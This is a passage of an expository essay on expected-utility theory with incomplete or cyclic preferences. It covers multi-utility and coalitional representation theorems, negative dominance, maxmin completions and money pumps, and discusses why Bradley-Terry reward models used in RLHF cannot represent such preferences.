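# Representing incomplete or cyclic human preferences with expected-utility models

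## Preferences over lotteries, expected utility and reward models

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a consistent person chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. It assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising this average, whether or not they have such numbers in mind. Two of the conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles and that their preferences never form a cycle. Experimenters have found people who violate one or the other, and theorists have worked out what can replace the single utility number in those cases.

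The training of AI chat systems uses a similar number. Developers collect human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one", fit a function called a reward model that gives every answer a score, and train the system to produce answers that score well. Scores on a single scale rank all answers from worst to best, so a reward model cannot represent incomplete or cyclic preferences.

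### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for example a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a holiday in Amsterdam. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Tossing a coin to decide which of two lotteries to play creates a third lottery, called a mixture of the two. In expected utility theory, this mixture is equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

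A preference relation records, for each pair of lotteries, whether the person considers the first at least as good as the second. The person strictly prefers p to q when p is at least as good as q but q is not at least as good as p. These strict preferences form the strict part of the relation. The person is indifferent when each lottery is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent, and the relation is incomplete.

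The four conditions, or axioms, appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) in roughly this form:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. Someone who can neither rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people reach the age of sixty" nor call them equal violates it.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as t, then p is at least as good as t. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
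- Continuity: if q lies between p and t in the ranking, some mixture of p and t is exactly as good as q. People who cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in equal proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

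The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate independence, even though it looks harmless in the holiday example. One ticket is drawn from 100. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, and many people choose the $2,500 option. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Under independence, those tickets should not affect which option people prefer.

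Most later work on relaxing the theory started from examples like this one and weakened independence. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) observed in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that completeness and transitivity had received far less attention, even though experiments had cast doubt on them too. They treat continuity as a technical regularity condition that no experiment could test.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

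Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number u(x), such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x under lottery p. Each sum runs over all outcomes and is the expected utility of one lottery.

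The function u is unique up to scale and origin, meaning that a·u + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. In the holiday example, suppose a person ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. To find the person's utilities, an interviewer offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until the person finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 3/4. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, and the two scales describe the same person equally well.

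So the gaps between utilities contain information that a plain ranking lacks, all of it derived from choices between lotteries. The theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two people may both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from their worst option to Cardiff, their best, even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which introduced their theorem, they conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives, and thought it might even be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither state a preference nor call the two equally desirable. They noted that a theory without the axiom would need a utility with several dimensions, but they did not develop such a theory. Later authors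 did, using sets of utility functions.

### Telling a missing preference from indifference

Whether anyone violates completeness depends partly on what "prefers" means. Some economists identify preference with choice, which makes completeness hold almost automatically, because a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made that judgement. This matters for reward models because a labeller who must click on one of two answers may have no preference between them, and the click alone does not show whether they had one.

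Gaps in preferences also differ in whether and how they can be closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that more information or thought would close in exactly one way, gaps that a person could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing would close. One of its examples of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

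A person who has no preference between two options and a person who is indifferent between them can behave alike, since both hesitate and both may pick at random. Philosophers separate the two with a test that Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better than the musical one. If the person still cannot rank them after that improvement, the original careers were not equally good.

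The argument assumes a form of transitivity, that anything better than A is also better than whatever is exactly as good as A. This assumption can fail for people who don't notice small differences. Suppose a coffee drinker dislikes sugar and notices a difference of 200 grains but not of 100. Cup A has 200 grains, cup B has 100, and the improved version of A has none. The drinker finds A and B equally good and prefers the improved cup to A, but can't tell the improved cup from B. These answers fit the test's pattern for incomplete preferences, although no preference is missing. An experimenter who relies on the test therefore needs improvements that the subject would notice in any comparison.

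Other objections concern what the test shows about value. Some philosophers hold that one career is better or the two are equal, but the person does not know which. John Broome and others attribute the hesitation to vagueness in the word "better", which makes it indeterminate which of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) holds. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being "on a par". These disputes matter less for representing preferences than for ethics, because on all these accounts, assigning each career a single utility number would attribute to the person a definite ranking, or an exact tie, that the person has not expressed.

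### Cycles, and weaker forms of transitivity

Hara and colleagues use two conditions weaker than transitivity. A preference relation is quasitransitive if its strict part is transitive, meaning that a person who strictly prefers p to q and q to t also strictly prefers p to t. It is acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Every transitive relation is quasitransitive and every quasitransitive relation is acyclic, but neither converse holds.

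The coffee drinker's preferences are quasitransitive but not transitive. In a row of 1,000 cups, the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before it. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference is therefore not transitive, so the whole relation is not transitive either. Strict preference is still transitive, because it appears only where the difference is large enough to taste, and larger differences are easier to taste. Someone who strictly prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C has preferences that are acyclic but not quasitransitive. Acyclicity guarantees that any finite set of options contains at least one to which the person prefers nothing else in the set.

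Some preferences form a cycle and so violate even acyclicity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Between any two boxes, she notices a difference in only one colour. The red ball is more attractive in box 1 than in box 2, the green ball in box 2 than in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 than in box 1. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

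The traditional argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has lost thirty cents and owns the stamp she started with. This works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, and a collector who remembers the last two might well stop. The argument gives people with cyclic preferences a reason to be careful, but it does not show that they have no such preferences.

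A group's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three voters. The first ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and transitive. In pairwise votes, voters 1 and 3 give A a majority over B, voters 1 and 2 give B a majority over C, and voters 2 and 3 give C a majority over A. Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

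This majority cycle arises because people disagree, not because anyone is confused. The two explanations cannot be told apart from the vote totals alone. One person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A would produce the same two-to-one totals by judging each pair three times and going against that tendency once per pair.

### From pairwise judgements to a reward model

Developers usually train language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. They then ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high reward.

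The second stage needs an assumption about how rewards lead to picks, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person picks answer y₁ over answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The log-odds of a pick, which are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite pick, equal the difference between the two rewards. Economists call this formula the binary logit model of choice.

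Fitting works by penalising the reward model for every pick it finds surprising. If a person chose answer y_w over answer y_l, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training changes the reward function so as to lower the average loss over all comparisons. A reward model that puts the chosen answer one point ahead pays about 0.31. It pays 0.69 if it rates the two answers equally and 1.31 if it puts the chosen answer one point behind. This is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Only differences within a prompt enter the formula, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The method is still standard practice: *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the default for reward models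 that learn from pairs.

The third stage trains the language model's policy, which is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt and therefore a lottery. Training maximises the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. Apart from the penalty, this is expected-utility maximisation with the reward r in place of the utility u. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons, but Raheja and Pochhi note that it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

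Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps between utilities through choices between lotteries, whereas the gaps between rewards reflect how often labellers agree when comparing single answers. If nine people in ten choose one answer over another, the reward gap is about 2.2, whether the better answer saves a life or fixes an obvious spelling mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, but training the policy to maximise the average score treats it as one.

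The Bradley-Terry model also assumes transitivity and completeness, the two conditions that people's preferences fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the model's assumptions, along with a single scalar reward and no differences between labellers, and says that these assumptions often fail in practice. If the model makes A the likelier pick over B, and B the likelier pick over C, then A has the highest reward of the three and must be the likelier pick over C, so the model cannot fit the majority cycle of Condorcet's three voters. The model assumes completeness because it assigns a probability to every pair of answers, including pairs that nobody could rank. Pooling many labellers adds an assumption about whose preferences count and for how much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the resulting score is not a neutral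 "human preference", since it depends on who judged which pairs and on the loss function.

Two questions remain. The first is which mathematical representation fits a person or group whose preferences are incomplete or cyclic, if a single utility function does not. The second is what happens in practice when developers fit a single reward model to such preferences anyway and train a policy on it.

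## Theorems on incomplete preferences

Most of expected utility theory still holds without the completeness axiom. A person who satisfies the other axioms but cannot rank every pair of lotteries still acts as if computing expected utilities, using several utility functions instead of one. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another only when every function gives it at least as high an expected utility.

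Joseph Raz's choice between law and the clarinet can serve as a running example. Suppose the person evaluates careers on two scales, u₁, which favours security, and u₂, which favours artistic satisfaction. Four options have these scores, with u₁ first:

- A, a career as a lawyer: (1, 0.2)
- A⁺, the same career with a slightly higher salary: (1.05, 0.25)
- B, a career as a clarinettist: (0.2, 1)
- D, a job in an orchestra's office: (0.5, 0.5)

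For this person, one lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high on both scales. The person therefore prefers A⁺ to A. A and B are unranked because A scores higher on u₁ and B scores higher on u₂. A⁺ and B are also unranked despite the raise, which is the pattern used in the small-improvement argument. D is unranked against both A and B, but a fair coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (0.6, 0.6), so the person prefers the toss to D.

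### Aumann's one-way utility

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of incomplete preferences in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). His theory parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but doesn't assume that people can compare every pair of options. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought other axioms also misdescribe real people, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

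Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions it must satisfy. If the person strictly prefers p to q, p must have the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, the two expected utilities must be equal. The converses need not hold. When p has the higher expected utility, the person may prefer p to q or may not rank them at all.

In the career example, the plain average of u₁ and u₂ is a utility of this kind. It gives A⁺ 0.65 and A 0.6, and the coin toss 0.6 and D 0.5, so it respects the person's two preferences. But it also gives B 0.6, as if the person were indifferent between A and B. A weighting of 70% on u₁ and 30% on u₂ respects the same two preferences, but gives A 0.76 and B 0.44, as if the person clearly preferred law. Neither function shows that A and B are unranked, so nobody could work out the person's preferences from either one alone.

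Such a function still helps with choosing. The person prefers no available lottery to one that maximises the function, because the function would give a preferred lottery a higher number.

In a correction to the 1962 paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, as u₁ and u₂ do here, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The paper's publication record also lists a second corrigendum, from 2019.

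### The multi-utility theorem

To recover the preferences from the numbers, one has to keep the whole set of utilities. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the result that now serves as the standard theorem in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates it and extends it. For a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation is transitive and continuous, satisfies independence, and counts every lottery as at least as good as itself, if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

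p is at least as good as q exactly when Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x) for every u in U.

The continuity axiom here differs from the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. With two utilities, usually no mixture of p and t matches q exactly, since one utility might need a 40% chance of p and the other a 60% chance. The axiom instead requires that if each lottery in a sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another sequence, and both sequences converge, the first limit is at least as good as the second.

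The proof is geometric. It begins by showing that only the difference between two lotteries matters. Suppose p is at least as good as q, and the difference p − q is a positive multiple of another difference, so that p − q = λ(r − s). Rearranging gives p + λs = q + λr. Now mix both p and q with s, in the same proportion. By independence,

(p + λs)/(1 + λ) is at least as good as (q + λs)/(1 + λ).

The lottery on the left equals (q + λr)/(1 + λ), so the comparison is between r and s, each mixed with q in the same proportion. Applying independence again shows that r is at least as good as s. A preference for p over q therefore amounts to a preference for moving probability in the direction from q to p, from any starting point and by any amount.

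We call these the favourable directions. Any positive multiple of a favourable direction is also favourable, so they form a cone. Transitivity makes the cone convex. If p is at least as good as q, and r at least as good as s, then ½p + ½r is at least as good as ½q + ½r, which is at least as good as ½q + ½s. The sum of two favourable directions is therefore favourable. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) derives the same structure for lotteries whose prizes also depend on uncertain events.

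A linear function of the difference between two lotteries is a difference in expected utility for some utility function u. The representation uses every u that gives all favourable directions a value of zero or more. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) explains the bipolar theorem from functional analysis, which implies that if the cone of favourable directions is closed and convex, it contains exactly the directions to which all these functions give a value of zero or more. If p is not at least as good as q, the direction p − q lies outside the cone, and a flat surface separates the two. That surface corresponds to a utility function under which p has lower expected utility than q.

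In the example, the favourable directions are those that lower neither score. Moving from A to B changes the scores by (−0.8, +0.8). This lowers u₁, and moving back lowers u₂, so neither direction is favourable. If the preferences were complete, then for every direction, either it or its opposite would be favourable. Unless the person were indifferent between everything, the cone of favourable directions would then fill half the space and have one flat boundary, which corresponds to essentially one utility function. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Without transitivity, the cone need not be convex, and Hara and colleagues represent that case with coalitions of utilities.

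We can also use this geometry to measure incomplete preferences. As Nau shows, each comparison a person makes adds one linear inequality, and the set contains the utilities that satisfy all of them. The earlier traveller was indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. A less decided traveller might say only that Bangkok is at least as good as a 60% chance of Cardiff and no better than an 85% chance. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility can then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.85.

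#### How far the set is unique

Different sets of utilities can represent the same preferences. The preferences don't change if we multiply a utility in the set by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include a weighted average of utilities already in the set. Leonetti's uniqueness result is that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, turn both into the same larger set.

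So {u₁, u₂} and {10u₁ + 3, u₂} represent the same preferences, and so does {u₁, u₂, ½u₁ + ½u₂}, because a lottery that does at least as well on both scales also does at least as well on their average. But replacing u₂ with the average changes the preferences, because A would then be at least as good as B, scoring 1 against 0.2 on u₁ and tying on the average. The set determines which directions are favourable but not the relative size of the two scales, which causes difficulties for rules based on the worst score.

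Leonetti proved that with infinitely many possible outcomes, the theorem still holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes if the outcomes can be listed in a sequence, and fails otherwise. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, found a similar limit in a more abstract setting, along with an extra condition under which the theorem holds in many larger spaces. Text meets Leonetti's condition, since all finite strings of characters can be listed in a sequence.

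### Continuity conditions that force completeness

The exact form of continuity matters a great deal for incomplete preferences, because two natural versions of it together rule out incompleteness.

Mixture continuity requires that, for any lotteries p, q and t, the set of probabilities at which a mixture of p and q is at least as good as t is closed, and likewise the set at which t is at least as good as the mixture. The Archimedean property, in its usual form, requires that if a person strictly prefers p to q, mixing a small enough chance of any third lottery into either one preserves that preference. When preferences are complete, mixture continuity implies the Archimedean property, so few people worry about which one they assume.

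The career example satisfies mixture continuity but violates the Archimedean property. A lottery that gives B with probability t and A otherwise scores 1 − 0.8t on u₁ and 0.2 + 0.8t on u₂. It is at least as good as D when both scores are at least 0.5, which holds for t from 0.375 to 0.625 inclusive. At t = 0.375 the scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so the person strictly prefers the lottery to D. Any increase in the chance of A lowers the second score below 0.5, and that strict preference disappears.

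Here a strict preference changes directly to no ranking, whereas with complete preferences it would pass through indifference before reversing. The lotteries at least as good as D are therefore exactly those strictly better than D. Mixture continuity requires the interval to include any endpoint strictly between 0 and 1, while the Archimedean property requires it to exclude any such endpoint. Both conditions can hold only if the interval is empty or covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

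Dubra showed in 2011 that, for lotteries over finitely many prizes, the two properties together with independence and transitivity make preferences complete, as long as the person strictly prefers at least one lottery to another. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra then reached the same conclusion with weaker assumptions in place of independence. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) derives both completeness and full transitivity without assuming independence. In place of transitivity, it assumes only that indifference is transitive and that swapping an option for an equally good one never undoes a strict preference.

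Anyone who wants to model incomplete preferences must therefore give up one of the two properties. The multi-utility theorem keeps mixture continuity. One could instead keep the Archimedean property in this example by saying that the person strictly prefers one lottery to another only when it scores strictly higher on both scales. The lottery at t = 0.375 would then be unranked against D. Galaabaatar and colleagues think that no observation could refute either property, even in principle. That makes their result awkward for anyone who assumes both by habit, because two untestable assumptions together rule out a substantive kind of preference.

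### Negative dominance

The person in the example prefers a coin toss between A and B to D, yet prefers neither A nor B to D. Lederman finds this hard to defend. Once the coin lands, the person is either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and prefers neither career to the job in the orchestra's office.

He turns the complaint into an axiom called negative dominance. It requires that a person strictly prefer lottery f to lottery g only if they strictly prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. For complete preferences this is nearly trivial, because it means that if every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, then g is at least as good as f. Incomplete preferences can violate the axiom, as those in the career example do.

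Lederman's main result shows that independence is enough to cause the problem, even without the assumption that people are represented by sets of utilities. The argument concerns a consumer who likes apples and oranges but cannot rank every trade between them, and who is neutral about risk in each fruit taken separately. The pair (4, −2) stands for gaining four apples and losing two oranges.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as no change, and the same goes for oranges. By independence, an even lottery over (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also exactly as good as no change.
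2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), which adds four oranges, and (0, −4) with (4, −4), which adds four apples. The lottery improves each time, so it is now better than no change.
3. Regroup the four outcomes. (4, 0) and (4, −4) have the same number of apples, and an even chance of either is as good as (4, −2). Likewise (0, 4) and (−4, 4) together are as good as (−2, 4).
4. By independence, an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) is better than no change.

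If the consumer cannot rank either of these two trades against no change, step 4 violates negative dominance. The argument does not use a set of utilities. Lederman also replaces risk neutrality with weaker assumptions that allow some risk aversion, and the conflict remains.

At least one of these principles must be rejected, and people disagree about which. Defenders of sets of utilities reject negative dominance. Their argument is most persuasive for a person who is unsure which utility scale is right. Whichever scale is right, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.6 and D has 0.5, so the toss is the better choice before the coin lands. The argument is less persuasive for someone who has no such doubts and cares about security and art in ways that do not trade off.

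Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue against a related appeal to final outcomes. In their cases, one gamble gives A⁺ if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while another gives B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the two gambles give outcomes that the person does not rank against each other. Yet the first gamble offers the same chances as the second with A upgraded to A⁺, and they argue that rationality requires preferring it. If so, preferences between gambles do not require a preference between the outcomes in each case. This does not refute negative dominance, which does not rule out this preference because the person prefers one possible outcome, A⁺, to another, A. Lederman proved that negative dominance is compatible with always preferring better chances of this kind.

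Another solution is to enlarge the set of utilities with a function that gives 1 to any career at least as good as D on both scales and 0 to everything else. D then scores 1, the coin toss scores 0, and the person no longer ranks the toss above D. Lederman shows that a set containing all such increasing functions satisfies both independence and negative dominance. But the person also becomes undecided about very simple gambles, such as an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, because taking the gamble has higher expected utility than refusing it under some functions in the set and lower under others.

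Lederman proposes weakening independence. He proved that a person can consistently satisfy negative dominance, prefer better chances, and use expected values for any lottery whose possible outcomes they can all rank against one another. He could not find a formula that assigns utilities to such preferences, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs to compute with them. He also admits that these failures of independence look nothing like Allais's and need their own justification.

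One can also reject incompleteness itself. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) apply negative dominance to what is better rather than to what a person prefers. They combine it with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They show that, given some background assumptions, the two principles cannot both hold if some values are incomparable, and they take this as an argument that values are comparable. A retitled version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, more cautiously argues against "many forms" of incompleteness.

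### Completing an incomplete preference

A person who has to pick a career needs some way to choose one, even if they haven't ranked all the options. A completion is a complete preference that keeps every ranking the person already has and adds the missing ones.

Weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ are the simplest completions. They satisfy independence, but someone has to choose the weights. Whatever the weights, either A or B scores at least 0.6, so no weighted average ranks D first among the three sure careers A, B and D, even though the person prefers neither A nor B to D.

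The maxmin rule instead ranks options by their worst score. A and B both get 0.2, D gets 0.5, and the coin toss between A and B gets 0.6, so the rule selects D when only sure careers are available. The rule violates independence. A and B tie, so mixing each of them half and half with B should preserve the tie. But mixing A with B gives the coin toss, which gets 0.6, and mixing B with itself gives B, which gets 0.2. The rule also ranks D strictly above both A and B but ranks a coin toss between them above D, which is stranger than anything in the incomplete preference.

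#### Sets of beliefs

Maxmin makes more sense when the two numbers reflect uncertainty about the world. Suppose the person has one utility function, and the numbers are each option's utilities in two possible states of the economy. A does well in the first state and B in the second. The person has no idea how likely each state is, so they consider every probability. A coin toss between A and B is now a hedge, since its expected utility is 0.6 in either state.

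Truman Bewley's model of such a person is a unanimity rule: one option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every belief in a set. This is the multi-utility idea with beliefs in place of utilities, and it leaves A and B unranked. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler characterised the maxmin rule, which is complete. It ranks each option f by

J(f) = the minimum, over all beliefs P in a set C, of the expected utility of f under P.

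They kept completeness and transitivity but weakened independence so that it applies only to mixtures with a constant option, such as D, whose prospects are the same in every state. Mixing A and B half and half with D gives (0.75, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.75), and the mixtures are still tied because D provides no hedge. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. With some standard conditions, these axioms determine a unique closed and convex set of beliefs and a utility function that is unique up to scale and origin.

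In 2010 Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues connected the two models by giving one decision-maker two preference relations. The incomplete relation contains the judgements the person could convince others are correct, and follows Bewley's unanimity rule. The complete relation governs what the person actually does. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, sets out the two axioms that link them. Consistency requires the complete relation to respect every ranking in the incomplete one. Caution requires that whenever the incomplete relation does not rank an option at least as good as a constant one, the complete relation ranks the constant one at least as good as that option.

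Those requirements fix the value of A at exactly 0.2, its worst case. A never yields less than 0.2, so it is provably at least as good as any constant option worth 0.2 or less, and consistency requires ranking it at or above all of these. It is not provably as good as a constant option worth more than 0.2, so caution requires ranking it at or below all of those. Adding caution to the unanimity rule therefore gives the maxmin rule, with the same set of beliefs in both.

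Caution is a strong assumption, though. Girlanda shows that if a person has several candidate completions in mind and respects whatever they all agree on, the final choice maximises a weighted combination of the candidates. Even a person who is pessimistic about the candidates ends up with the maxmin rule only in special cases, for instance if one candidate satisfies caution and the person is willing to give it all the weight.

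#### Sets of utilities, and the problem of scale

Worst-case reasoning works with beliefs because every belief averages the same utility function, so the results are in the same units. Two different utility functions have no common unit. Multiplying u₁ by 10 does not change the incomplete preference at all, but it changes which score is the worst:

| Option | Scores (u₁, u₂) | Worst score | Worst, with u₁ × 10 | Worst, with u₂ × 10 |
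|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A⁺ | (1.05, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| B | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss, A or B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The coin toss ranks first on the original scales, but B ranks first if u₁ is multiplied by ten, and A⁺ ranks first if u₂ is multiplied by ten. The result depends on the choice of scales, which the person's preferences do not determine. The same is true of any worst-case rule over several dimensions of reward.

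Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid the problem of how to scale each utility function by converting utilities into amounts of money. For each utility function in the set, their rule finds a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount exactly as good as the lottery under that function. It then ranks the lottery by the smallest of these amounts. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is $50 if utility equals money. If utility is the square root of money, the expected utility is 5 and the certainty equivalent is $25. With both functions in the set, the lottery's value under the rule is $25, and multiplying the square-root function by 10 doesn't change it.

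The rule values a risky lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent across the utility functions. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every function, so the rule values it at exactly that amount. The rule therefore favours certainty, as many people do in Allais's first choice. Like the maxmin rule over beliefs, the model can arise as a cautious completion of an incomplete preference.

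The method requires sure outcomes that every utility function ranks in the same order, such as amounts of money. Law, music and the office job do not form such a scale. One could value each career by the money that would compensate for giving it up, but that introduces a new measure, and a different measure might give a different ranking.

Beliefs and utilities can also both be imprecise. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms yield a set of functions that each assign a value to every prize in every state, but only one of these functions has to split into a probability for the state and a utility for the prize. He needs a stronger axiom to make all the important ones split. Even then, he argues, the split rests on a convention that no choice could test, because caring more about prizes in one state leads to the same choices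 as thinking that state more likely.

### The money pump for completeness

The money pump also has a version for incomplete preferences. An agent starts with A⁺. A dealer offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. The dealer then offers A for B, and again the agent may accept. It now has A, which is worse than the A⁺ it could have kept. Lederman cites Johan Gustafsson's 2022 work among the existing arguments that incomplete preferences are irrational.

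The money pump is a weaker argument against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. The stamp collector with cyclic preferences wanted every swap and paid for each one. This agent doesn't want either swap but has no objection to them, so its preferences allow the loss but give it no reason to make the swaps.

The usual reply is that the agent can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A⁺ for B, it refuses A. It can finish with A⁺ or B, and it has no preference between them. As long as it can always keep what it has, no series of trades can leave it with something worse than an option it passed up.

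A drawback of the policy is that two agents may both hold B and be offered A, yet one must refuse while the other may accept, only because the first once owned A⁺. Those who think rational choice should depend only on what can still happen object to this. They can add that the agent, having chosen B over A⁺, now acts as if B were at least as good as A⁺, so its behaviour comes to resemble a completed preference. Defenders can accept this resemblance, because the preferences are still incomplete and the agent could just as well have kept A⁺ and refused B.

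Another safeguard is to trade only when every utility favours the trade. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent of this kind, made up of two parts with different tastes in pizza. Chance decides which pizza is on offer, and either part can veto the trade. In the career example, such an agent never gives up A⁺ for B, so the pump cannot start. But suppose it holds D and will be offered either A or B with equal probability. It vetoes whichever arrives and stays at (0.5, 0.5). If it had committed in advance to accepting either offer, its expected scores would have been (0.6, 0.6), which is better on both scales. Whether this counts as a loss depends on negative dominance, because anyone who accepts that axiom denies that the commitment was better than D.

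## Theorems on cyclic preferences that keep the independence axiom

The multi-utility theorem drops completeness but still needs transitivity. Hara and colleagues dropped both. They proved that any preferences satisfying independence and reflexivity, the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself, still have a form of expected-utility representation. One set of utility functions is no longer enough to describe these preferences, so the representation uses a collection of sets.

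### A representation by coalitions

A reflexive preference relation over lotteries satisfies independence if and only if there is a collection 𝒰 of sets of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when every set U in 𝒰 contains some u with Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x).

Hara and colleagues call this a coalitional minmax expected utility representation. They picture each utility function as a rational "self" within the person and each set as a coalition of selves. A coalition blocks p in favour of q if all its members strictly prefer q. The person considers p at least as good as q if no coalition blocks p in favour of q. A self can belong to several coalitions.

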